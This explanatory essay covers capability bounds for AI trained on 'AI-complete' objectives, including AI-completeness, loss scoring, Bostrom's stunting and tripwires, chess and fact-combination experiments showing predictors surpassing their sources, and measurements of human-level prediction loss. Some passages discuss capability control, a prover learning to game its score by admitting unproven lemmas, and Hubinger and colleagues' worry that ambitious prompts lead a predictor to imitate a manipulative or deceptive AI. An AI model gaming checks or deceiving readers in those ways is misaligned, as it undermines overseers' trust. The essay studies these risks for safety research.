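# Bounding capability while training on an AI-complete objective

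## AI-complete objectives and what a capability bound must do

Developers train modern AI systems with a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve a score, called the training objective. Some objectives take little computation to evaluate but are very hard to do well on, such as predicting the next word of an arbitrary page of text or proving mathematical theorems. Many researchers suspect that only a system with general intelligence (the ability to learn and reason about nearly any subject) could do such tasks really well. They informally call these tasks "AI-complete".

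A system that became good enough at one of these tasks might also have dangerous generality, meaning ability broad and strong enough to cause catastrophic harm across many domains, through misuse or its own actions. A much less capable system could still translate, summarise or write code. Researchers have therefore proposed capability bounds, which are limits on training meant to keep a system's abilities below a chosen level. Proposed bounds include stopping training once a model predicts text as well as a person does, capping the computation and data used in training, keeping some subjects out of the training text, and rewarding each action only for its immediate result.

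### An analogy without a proof

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. By 1987 Erik Mueller was using the term in a doctoral dissertation on daydreaming. He wrote that daydreaming was another AI-complete problem, and that anyone who solved one problem in artificial intelligence could solve all the others. Eric Raymond added the term to the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, in 1991.

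The original term, NP-complete, has an exact meaning. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a solution may take far longer than checking one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that a problem L is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method for L would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Mathematicians prove the second condition by giving a reduction, an efficient procedure that turns any instance of the other problem into questions about L. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of NP-completeness for all 21 problems on Richard Karp's classic 1972 list.

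Nothing comparable exists for "AI-complete". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, tried to copy the definition by calling a problem AI-complete if a human can solve it and every other AI problem converts into it in polynomial time. But most AI problems have no formal statement to convert. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) makes this objection to a published argument that learning to behave like a human is computationally intractable. That argument describes its target only informally, as the pairs of situations and behaviours one would observe in people, and nobody can prove a reduction to a target that isn't rigorously defined.

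In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call the test AI-complete because an examiner can pose most problems of interest as questions. The same informal argument applies to text prediction, because the answer to a written question is the text that comes next.

In complexity theory, completeness means little if the conversion from one problem to another can be as powerful as the problems themselves. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that, under polynomial-time conversion, every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time is "complete" for its class. The label "AI-complete" has a similar weakness. If a clever person does the hard thinking while turning a problem into a question, a correct answer is weak evidence of the machine's ability.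 Converting a problem into text prediction is mostly clerical. Converting one into theorem proving often isn't, because somebody must first state the problem formally, and there is no agreed formal statement of whether a treaty is fair or a joke is funny. Theorem proving therefore has a weaker claim to the label. Its claim rests on a hunch that finding hard proofs takes the same planning and invention as hard thinking elsewhere.

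### How the two objectives keep score

A text predictor reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The score is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative log probability of the actual tokens, so lower is better. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

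Take the sentence "The rice stayed hard because the hut stood at altitude", and suppose a model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.25. Over those three tokens,

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.02 + \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.25) = \tfrac{1}{3}(3.91 + 0.69 + 1.39) \approx 2.00 \text{ nats}$$

and the perplexity is about 7.4. Now take a second model with equally good grammar and no trace of the fact that water boils at a lower temperature high up. It gives "altitude" a probability of only 0.001. Its loss is 3.84 nats and its perplexity is 46. The score concerns nothing except the next token, and yet a bit of physics moved it. The next page might call for contract law, or Portuguese, or a guess at what a grieving character will say to her brother.

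The logarithm discourages overconfident forecasts. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and the reward equals the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast of 80 percent scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term). A forecast of 100 percent scores 0.8, so this simpler rule rewards overconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast has an average loss of 0.50 nats, a forecast of 99 percent has an average loss of 0.93, and a forecast of 100 percent incurs an infinite loss the first time it is wrong.

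Logarithms are also convenient because the score for two questions taken together equals the sum of the scores for each in turn, so how one divides a prediction into parts doesn't matter. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, no other rule that rewards honest probabilities has this property.

Theorem proving has a blunter score, because each proof is either accepted or rejected. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement in a formal language and a candidate proof, and tests whether each step follows by the permitted rules. The training objective is the number of proofs it accepts. Lean, the system behind the NP-completeness proofs above, contains such a checker. As with the problems in NP, checking a proof is usually quick even when finding it took years, and persuasive wording doesn't get an invalid proof accepted.

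The checker has gaps. It certifies only the formal statement it is given, so a proof of a mistranslated theorem still gets full marks. Proof software also commonly lets a user "admit" a lemma, which means assuming it without proof. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* notes that another library's central hardness result depends on an admitted lemma. A training score has to reject proofs that use admitted lemmas, or the system will learn to admit whatever is hard to prove. Engineers can list and close these gaps, but nobody can say the same of the gaps in a score like "the user found this answer helpful".

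### Why safety researchers like such objectives

Training on an AI-complete objective, such as prediction loss or accepted proofs, is attractive because the score doesn't have to measure which goals the AI pursues. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about one outcome over another. Predictions are judged against what actually happened, so good predictors with the same information converge on similar answers. Steering can aim at different outcomes, so two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Nobody has a simple score that can't be gamed for whether an AI is steering towards what people want, but developers using these objectives don't need one for the training itself. The scores they use are narrow and hard to misstate, and scoring well still requires broad capability.

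The same supplement warns against concluding that a pure predictor must be harmless. Predicting a physical system very well may require devising a theory, designing an experiment, noticing halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and changing course. Even choosing which thought to think next is a small act of steering. This argument is about superhuman prediction and doesn't establish how much planning a text model of any given quality has learned. But it does show that a clean score doesn't guarantee anything about the machinery that training builds to meet it.

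Neither score has a built-in stopping point, either. Text prediction has no ceiling at human ability, and there is always a harder theorem to prove. If a predictor still makes some mistake, more data and computation may well remove it without further thought from the developer. This is useful in an engineering project, but it means that a developer who wants the system to stay weak has to impose the limit from outside the objective.

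### Complete only above some level

NP-completeness concerns exact solutions to every instance of a problem, while the training score for an AI-complete objective gives partial credit, averaged over the examples in the training data. This difference between the two kinds of completeness matters more for safety than the missing proof.

A model can make some progress on an AI-complete objective with very little capability. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. A table of which words tend to follow which does much better, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from hand-written rules, likewise solved restricted versions of supposedly AI-complete tasks but failed when circumstances changed. Machine translation was considered AI-complete for decades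 and is now a routine use of language models. This could be evidence that the models have become fairly general or that good translation never needed general intelligence, and "AI-complete" is too loosely defined for us to tell which.

"Text prediction is AI-complete" is shorthand for the claim that predicting text below some unknown loss requires general intelligence. The shorthand leaves out the threshold, and a capability bound could work only because training produces something less than a general intelligence until the loss falls below it. A successful bound has to stop the system after it becomes useful but before it reaches general intelligence. No bound can do this unless the system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

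Abilities do not have to rise in step with the average score, so one number may not track both levels. In the rice example, knowing the fact about boiling lowered the loss on the word "altitude" by about 5.5 nats. If a word that depends on that fact turns up once in every thousand tokens, learning the fact lowers the average loss by less than 0.006 nats. A model could gain or lack an entire subject with little change in its overall loss. A system could also become dangerous early, by being strong at one harmful thing while weak at most others. It would fall short of dangerous generality as defined above, but it could still harm people.

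### Bostrom's stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this predicament in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), before large language models existed. To explain how the builders of an AI far more capable than people could avoid a catastrophe, he separated methods that shape what the AI wants from methods that limit what it can do, which he called capability control. Capability control includes confining the system, giving it incentives to cooperate, and setting "tripwires", which are tests that trigger a shutdown if, for example, some ability crosses a threshold. It also includes stunting, which means running the AI on slow hardware, cutting its memory, or restricting the data it receives. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal to limit an AI's computing power and memory is also a form of stunting. A rule that halts training at a chosen score combines stunting with a tripwire.

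Bostrom thought stunting an AI posed a dilemma. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the book, similarly describes the difficulty of limiting an AI enough to avoid danger while keeping it useful. The claim is that builders would have trouble finding the right level of stunting for a system they didn't fully understand. Neither summary contains an argument that no such level exists.

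Restricting the data might avoid the dilemma by leaving the AI clever but ignorant. Bostrom considered an AI that processes only facts about peptide chemistry, and he doubted that this would be reliable. A dataset that looks narrow to people may imply facts about other subjects or bear on them in ways nobody has noticed, and a strong enough reasoner could work out a good deal from very little data. These worries grow with the system's ability, so they have much less force against a model of moderate ability than against the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

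Readers of *Superintelligence 13* tried to make the idea workable in the comments. One suggested making subjects such as weapons, chip design, programming languages and genetics taboo. This reader argued that an AI ignorant of advanced technology could be tested safely and would still make a good household robot. Another replied that the taboo on structured programming might be impossible to impose, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence.

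A more recent objection is that stunting limits the wrong thing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes three routes by which an agent can affect the world: intelligence working through knowledge and control, know-how working through control, and control alone. "Control" means the set of actions open to the system. A cap on intelligence does not stop a mediocre system with a good recipe and access to a laboratory from doing harm by the second route.

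Luuk supports the argument by modelling research as a search among hypotheses. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, a ratio of 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. In the simulations, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

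The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the model, an agent can use intelligence only to choose among the available hypotheses, not to devise a more efficient test or reason out the answer without one. Luuk also accepts that the protection weakens in purely digital domains, where trial and error is fast. The division into routes is still useful without the simulation. Capping computation mainly restricts intelligence, and removing subjects from the training text mainly restricts knowledge, so either bound can work as designed and still leave another route open.

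### Four questions for any bound

Bostrom's dilemma is too general to settle whether a particular proposal works. It breaks down into questions that evidence can bear on:

1. What quantity does the bound limit? It has to be something that a developer can measure and stop at, such as loss, arithmetic operations, the subjects in the training text, or how far ahead the reward looks.
2. Does limiting that quantity limit dangerous ability? The quantity is a stand-in, and the example of the rice shows how loosely an average score can be tied to any one piece of knowledge.
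3. Does the limit survive what happens after training? Developers go on to tune a finished model on new examples, connect it to tools, and let it work for longer on each problem. A limit on the original training restricts none of this by itself.
4. What useful work remains?

The fourth question matters for safety as well as for commercial value. *Superintelligence 13* observes that capability control may only delay the problem, since an unrestrained AI can overtake a restrained one as soon as some other developer is less careful. It adds that this might be too pessimistic, because a restrained system could be almost as useful as an unrestrained one, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. Which view is right depends on how much work the restrained system can do.

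## Why learning to predict human text does not stop at human ability

Predicting a text is a different task from writing it, so a system trained to predict human text is not necessarily limited to the ability of the people who wrote it. If it were, the training data would bound its capability without the developer giving anything up, and a text predictor might not need any other bound.

### Predicting a line can be harder than writing it

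Yudkowsky (2023) illustrates this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet. (GPTs are OpenAI's text predictors.) Each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "10403, 101, 103" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a system predicting the line has to work out from 10403 that 101 comes next. That is manageable with five digits, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer for a product of many hundreds of digits.

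The loss reflects this difference. Suppose each prime has 100 digits and each digit is one token. A predictor that can't factor the product can do little better than guess each digit of the first prime, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per digit and roughly 230 nats in total. The second prime then adds almost nothing to the loss, because it follows by division. A predictor that could factor would avoid the 230 nats, and training would reward that reduction exactly as it rewards one from better grammar. If the primes had come first in the list and the product last, predicting the product would have taken only multiplication. So the difficulty depends on the order in which information appears in the text, and has little to do with the writer's intelligence.

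Yudkowsky objects to calling language models imitators because a predictor has to put its probability on the particular line that came next, while someone forging a realistic list could choose any primes.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The scientists who wrote a results section learned the results by running the experiment, while a predictor has to guess them from the description of the method. A reporter writes down the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Even mistakes can take more knowledge to predict than to make. Knowing the correct spellings, as well as a bad speller's habits, helps a system predict which words that person will get wrong. If the system then plays the part of the bad speller, it will misspell the same words, and an observer who judged its ability by those misspellings would underestimate it.

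### Harder than what?

Yudkowsky went on to claim, as a mathematical truth, that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that text prediction has no ceiling at human intelligence but replied that this further claim was wrong. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no ceiling either. In the limit, predicting what reaches the human retina is as hard as predicting the internet. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who helped analyse the data behind the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a predictive model of the combined output of a vast number of particle collisions.

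On this view, nobody can rank two tasks by difficulty without fixing a level of performance for each. Predicting visual input well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but this compares ordinary performance with nearly perfect performance. If the second task is to predict the internet as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, it is unclear which task is harder. Kulveit expected people to fail at GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level (the next section gives measured human scores) and GPT-4 to fail at the human task. One failure doesn't settle which system is more capable. Few people would conclude much from the fact that a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't.

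Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against the belief that training on human text can't produce anything smarter than the people who wrote it, and Kulveit agreed that this belief is false. As a later commenter on the post put it, the prediction objective doesn't stop rewarding improvements once a system reaches human level. That point is enough to refute the idea that training on human text limits capability to human level without further measures, and Kulveit's correction doesn't change it.

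The correction does block the inference from "the objective rewards superhuman ability" to "models will acquire it". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that listens to someone making up nonsense words and gives the next one a probability of 20%. Kulveit thought such a mind would be far beyond superintelligence, and so a poor guide to anything with limited data and computation. A bounded system would do better to use its capacity on ordinary sentences. Similarly, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but imagining a mind that could do so teaches us very little about people. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't predict the list of primes once the primes are large.

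The argument therefore shows that human ability is not a ceiling, but it does not show how capable any real model will become. That depends partly on where a model's skills come from. Kulveit was unsure whether GPT-4 had worked out clever methods independently, because they help with prediction, or had absorbed methods reflected in human text. He expected a mixture. If most of the skill is absorbed, progress should get harder near the top of human ability, where there are few examples to absorb. Neither man offered data on this.

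### The chess experiment

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a model trained to imitate people is limited to their level of ability. They trained small, 50-million-parameter transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next character in records of human chess games. The games came from about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model saw only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received no picture of the board, no rules and no reward for winning. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

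The chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, even though they had learned only by predicting those players' moves.

The models exceeded their sources only when the temperature was low (0.001). Temperature adjusts a model's probabilities before the program draws a move from them. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it. Near zero, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

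Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the problem a low temperature is necessary. Suppose k players all face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. A perfect predictor's probabilities are then the average of theirs. If R is the average quality of the moves that a player or model chooses, then at a temperature of 1

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

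because an average can't exceed its largest member. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote. Imagine ten players in the same position, four of whom would find the good move while the other six would each blunder in a different way. The model gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. At a temperature of 1 it plays the good move four times in ten, and near zero it plays it every time. But if the six would all fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time too.

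The measured gains fit this explanation. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average. The improvement was large in a few positions and small in most, as one would expect if weak players play sensibly until they make one bad mistake. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

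The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was too uniform. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but players rated 1500 all lack skills that a 2000 player has. In common positions, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because three datasets and one network size can't rule out that about 1500 is the limit for models this small.

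Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models scored higher on a reading-comprehension test at lower temperatures. Removing noise therefore helps outside chess too, but the result doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

### Combining what different authors know

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified two further ways for a predictor to beat its sources. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Their training data consisted of paragraphs written by invented experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others.

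When the experts' errors were independent, the chess result reappeared in a stronger form. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. This happened because the roughly twenty experts who gave the right answer usually outnumbered those who gave any particular wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

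The second route works without a vote because people write more about what they know. Take a lawyer who gets 90% of legal questions right and 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite scores. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 55%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a predictor sampling at a temperature of 1 also scores 55%. If each instead writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, the predictor scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. The chess proof excludes this case by assuming equal contributions, an assumption real authors rarely satisfy. In the experiments, a model trained on text from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

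The third route is to answer a question that no single author could. One expert might know who wrote a book and another might know where that writer was born, while nobody knows where the book's author was born. After training on 80,000 two-step facts of this kind that some expert did know, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the unknown ones correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a fact that some expert had known. A test that allowed only immediate answers would therefore have missed much of the model's ability to combine facts.

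These results show that a model isn't limited to the ability of any individual author, but it could still be limited to what all the authors knew between them. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills. Even within that collective limit, a system with every specialist's knowledge, fewer mistakes and some ability to combine what it knows could be very dangerous without having any original ideas.

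Any ceiling set by human text may also not matter in practice for long. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were supplementing the prediction of human text with synthetic data and other kinds of training.

### Asking only for what people could have written

A weaker ceiling applies to what users request. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of text that might have been collected as its training data. A prompt is then evidence, and the model predicts what probably follows, given that the prompt's text exists. They propose choosing prompts whose most likely continuation is the work of a capable person or group, and never requesting anything beyond that.

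A predictor used in this way can unintentionally hide abilities it has. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists, as a real document with that title probably would. When the title presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. If no present-day author could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a model predicting present-day authors won't do it at that level either, even if it can.

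This ceiling limits elicited capability, which is what the model does in a given use. It doesn't change latent capability, which is what the model could do with the best prompting, tuning and tools. The chess models show how easily such a limit can be removed. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001, with no change to the weights, was enough to take them from within their teachers' range to well beyond it.

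Hubinger and colleagues think an overambitious request can be dangerous because it changes the author that the model is predicting. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, a prompt that implies brilliant research will likewise suggest an AI author, and that AI might be trying to manipulate its readers. They report that GPT-3.5 ended one essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", though fine-tuning might have biased the model towards this, and it answered "Sophia" when they asked for the author at the start of the essay.

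They also argue that there is a limit to how improbable a safe request can be. Let q be the probability the model gives to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and h the probability that people would produce text matching the prompt. A superintelligence could fake whatever evidence the prompt contains, so the probability of a match if it exists is close to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it lies behind the text is then about

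$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)h}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that q is one in a million. If the chance that people would produce the text is one in a thousand, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is about 0.1%. If the chance that people would produce it is one in a billion, the chance that the AI wrote it is 99.9%. A prompt can mention events that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories, but it can't push the risk below the level set by q. Removing recent or AI-written text from the training data might lower q itself, but would make the model somewhat less useful.

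How much harm would follow is less certain. A model of modest ability can only guess what a superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence, whose advice nobody should trust. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the model's output, but it is weaker support for their cautious working assumption that merely looking at such output is always fatal.

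The same reasoning limits how people can use the predictor for long projects. If they feed each predicted year of research back in as the start of the next, the prompt becomes less plausible each time, because a year's worth of research seems to have appeared overnight. Users could instead run many short predictions in parallel, but if each has an independent probability p of imitating a deceptive AI, they should expect to encounter one after roughly 1/p runs.

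Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model for no more than it can do. A developer could rank prompts from most to least plausible, measure the quality of the answers, and stop where quality stops improving, since less plausible prompts would add risk without benefit. They hope careful prompting can safely reach what they call the "max human" level, which covers whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. A model limited to that level could still do a great deal of useful work, and even a predictor that could only repeatedly reproduce one researcher's best days would be valuable.

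The method fails above the "max human" level, and they acknowledge that it doesn't scale indefinitely. Work that no group of humans could do has no plausible human author, so asking a model for it amounts to asking for an AI's work. They hope that the first models able to transform society will have abilities below this level and can help make their successors safe.

The plan also assumes that the model remains a predictor. If fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or rewards) changes that, none of these safety arguments apply, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure when that happens. Even with a pure predictor, everyone with access must keep to the careful prompts. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a rival laboratory with an equally good model, and about a curious employee who asks for stock prices in the year they plan to retire. Trying another prompt takes almost no effort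 compared with training another model.

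## Stopping training at human-level loss

The prediction objective does not itself limit a model's capability, so a developer could impose a limit by stopping training once the model predicts text as well as a person does. Training would stop at the human-level loss, which is the loss a person would get when predicting the next token of the same text. The rule is easy to apply because developers already track the loss throughout training. It also has some intuitive appeal, because if predicting text very well takes general intelligence, a model that predicts only as well as people do might be about as intelligent as people. Such a model could do a great deal of useful work.

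To apply the rule, somebody has to know what the human-level loss is.

### Early estimates

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the best-known estimate in 1951. He wanted to measure the entropy of printed English, which is an ideal predictor's average surprise per character. In place of an ideal predictor, he used his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, who guessed at passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. He estimated the entropy at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character (a bit is about 0.69 nats). *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a forum post by three AI safety researchers, converts this to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, at 4.5 characters per token.

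That range is far too wide for a stopping rule. The same researchers later measured two open models on a general collection of text. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, and GPT-J, which is nearly fifty times larger, had a perplexity of about 12. Both fall inside Shannon's range. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had subjects bet a share of their capital on each next letter, which gave a higher estimate than Shannon's.

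Another number, a human perplexity of 12 per word, circulated after Steve Omohundro quoted it in a 2020 talk alongside 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. If both numbers were right and comparable, the rule would have let GPT-3 train for much longer. But Shen and colleagues, who produced the human figure in 2017, based it on raters' judgements of how human a sentence looked, on a scale from 0 to 3, and not on people's predictions. They fitted a cubic curve relating these judgements to the perplexity of the language models they had, then extended it far past the best of them to get a "human" value. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) rejects the figure mainly because of this extrapolation.

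### Two prediction games

Shlegeris and colleagues expanded the forum post into this paper, which they revised in 2024. They had people and models predict the same web text. They built two games, one that scored the single best guess and one that estimated perplexity.

In the guessing game, players worked through a random passage one token at a time, typing their best guess for the next token and then seeing the right answer. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

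People had scored similarly in earlier experiments. Shlegeris and colleagues cite Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who found that the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In 1997 Owens and colleagues tested eight people on filling in missing words, who got 26% right even though they could also see the words after each gap.

However, the share of correct guesses isn't the loss, and no person can write out a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens. Asking for the probability of the right token would reveal it. In the perplexity game, people judge two tokens at a time, which avoids both problems.

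Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x after some passage, and y for the token that really came next. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\frac{1}{h(y)} = \sum_{x}\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

so the person's probability for the right token follows from how likely they find every other token relative to it. A player who thinks x has an 80% chance of being the real next token, given that it is either x or y, is implying a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4.

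Asking for 50,000 ratios per passage would still be hopeless, but nearly all of them are close to zero. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which means examining mostly the terms likely to matter and then correcting for having favoured them. They had GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, propose n tokens. If g(x) is the probability that GPT-2-small proposes x, then

$$\frac{1}{h(y)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{g(x_i)}\cdot\frac{h(x_i)}{h(y)}$$

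Dividing by g(x) stops tokens that the model proposes often from counting too much. For example, suppose a language has three words, the right word is "on", and a player privately gives "on", "in" and "at" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The ratios to "on" are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so h("on") is 1/2. If GPT-2-small proposes the words with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, dividing each ratio by the probability of proposing that word gives 2.5, 1.25 and 2.5. Their average over many proposals is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 2.5, which is also 2. The player's loss on this word is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and averaging such losses over many passages gives the human loss. To reduce the noise, the researchers estimated the difference between the human loss and GPT-2-small's loss, then added GPT-2-small's loss, which they could compute exactly.

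Players knew that a language model had written the wrong option, so a player might try to spot the machine's choice instead of judging the passage. A player who believed GPT-2-small wrote just like the internet should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing. The scoring rule corrected for this by multiplying the reward for each outcome by GPT-2-small's probability for the token that turned out to be real. With this weighting, the player's beliefs about the model cancel out, and the best answer is the honest comparison h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)).

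Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. The forum post reported that they did worse than every model tested, including a toy network with two layers. The revised paper concludes more cautiously that people are consistently worse than relatively small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2-large, and that some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice. One of the researchers later wrote that peer review had shown the original results to be slightly overstated, but was still confident that the smallest models anyone uses in practice beat people easily.

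Several of the paper's caveats concern handicaps on the players. They could choose only 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring hard to follow. Human perplexity was probably high partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their hunches. Tokens are also awkward for people to predict, since a token may be a word fragment, with or without a leading space. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because people struggle with fragments or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict well. The same restriction didn't change the conclusion from the perplexity game.

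Another error is that the method tends to underestimate the players' loss, because a few proposals per passage will usually miss the rare ones that would have added a lot to the sum. In a check on models with known losses, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low with about 40 proposals per passage, and the game had only about 10.

### Was the contest fair?

A commenter on the forum post objected that the players and the models weren't doing the same task. A player has to read a screen, turn a hunch into an explicit guess and click a button, with hardly any practice, while the model receives the text directly and has trained on nothing else. The commenter said the model would score zero if it had to use the same website. They suspected that the brain's language areas predict text far better than people can report, since people at the time read, wrote and did mathematics better than language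 models did. Another commenter pointed out that people call Go programs superhuman by comparison with professionals who were selected from a large population and trained for years, and that nobody has trained like that at guessing tokens.

Reading speed is a check that doesn't depend on conscious guesses. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare the probability a model gives each word with how long readers spend on it. In older studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times more closely. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 on, because newer models predicted words better than readers did. This supports the result of the games only indirectly, because reading speed also depends on things other than prediction.

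The cloze task, the traditional way to get human word probabilities, doesn't supply a human-level loss. People complete a sentence, and the share who give a word is taken as its probability. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that this can't reliably estimate low probabilities. With 40 subjects, a word that nobody offers gets a probability of zero, and if that word comes next, the loss is infinite. According to Oh and Linzen, distinguishing the probabilities of two unlikely words would take many millions of participants.

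The commenter may be right that people predict better than they can say. If so, the rule would permit more training, perhaps much more, but nobody would know when to stop, because no experiment has measured how well people predict when they don't have to state their predictions.

### Where the rule would stop

If the measured human scores are taken at face value, stopping at human-level loss would end training at about the level of GPT-2 (2019), or earlier. Such a model would be well short of dangerous generality, but it would write less coherently than a person and could do very little of the work people want from AI systems.

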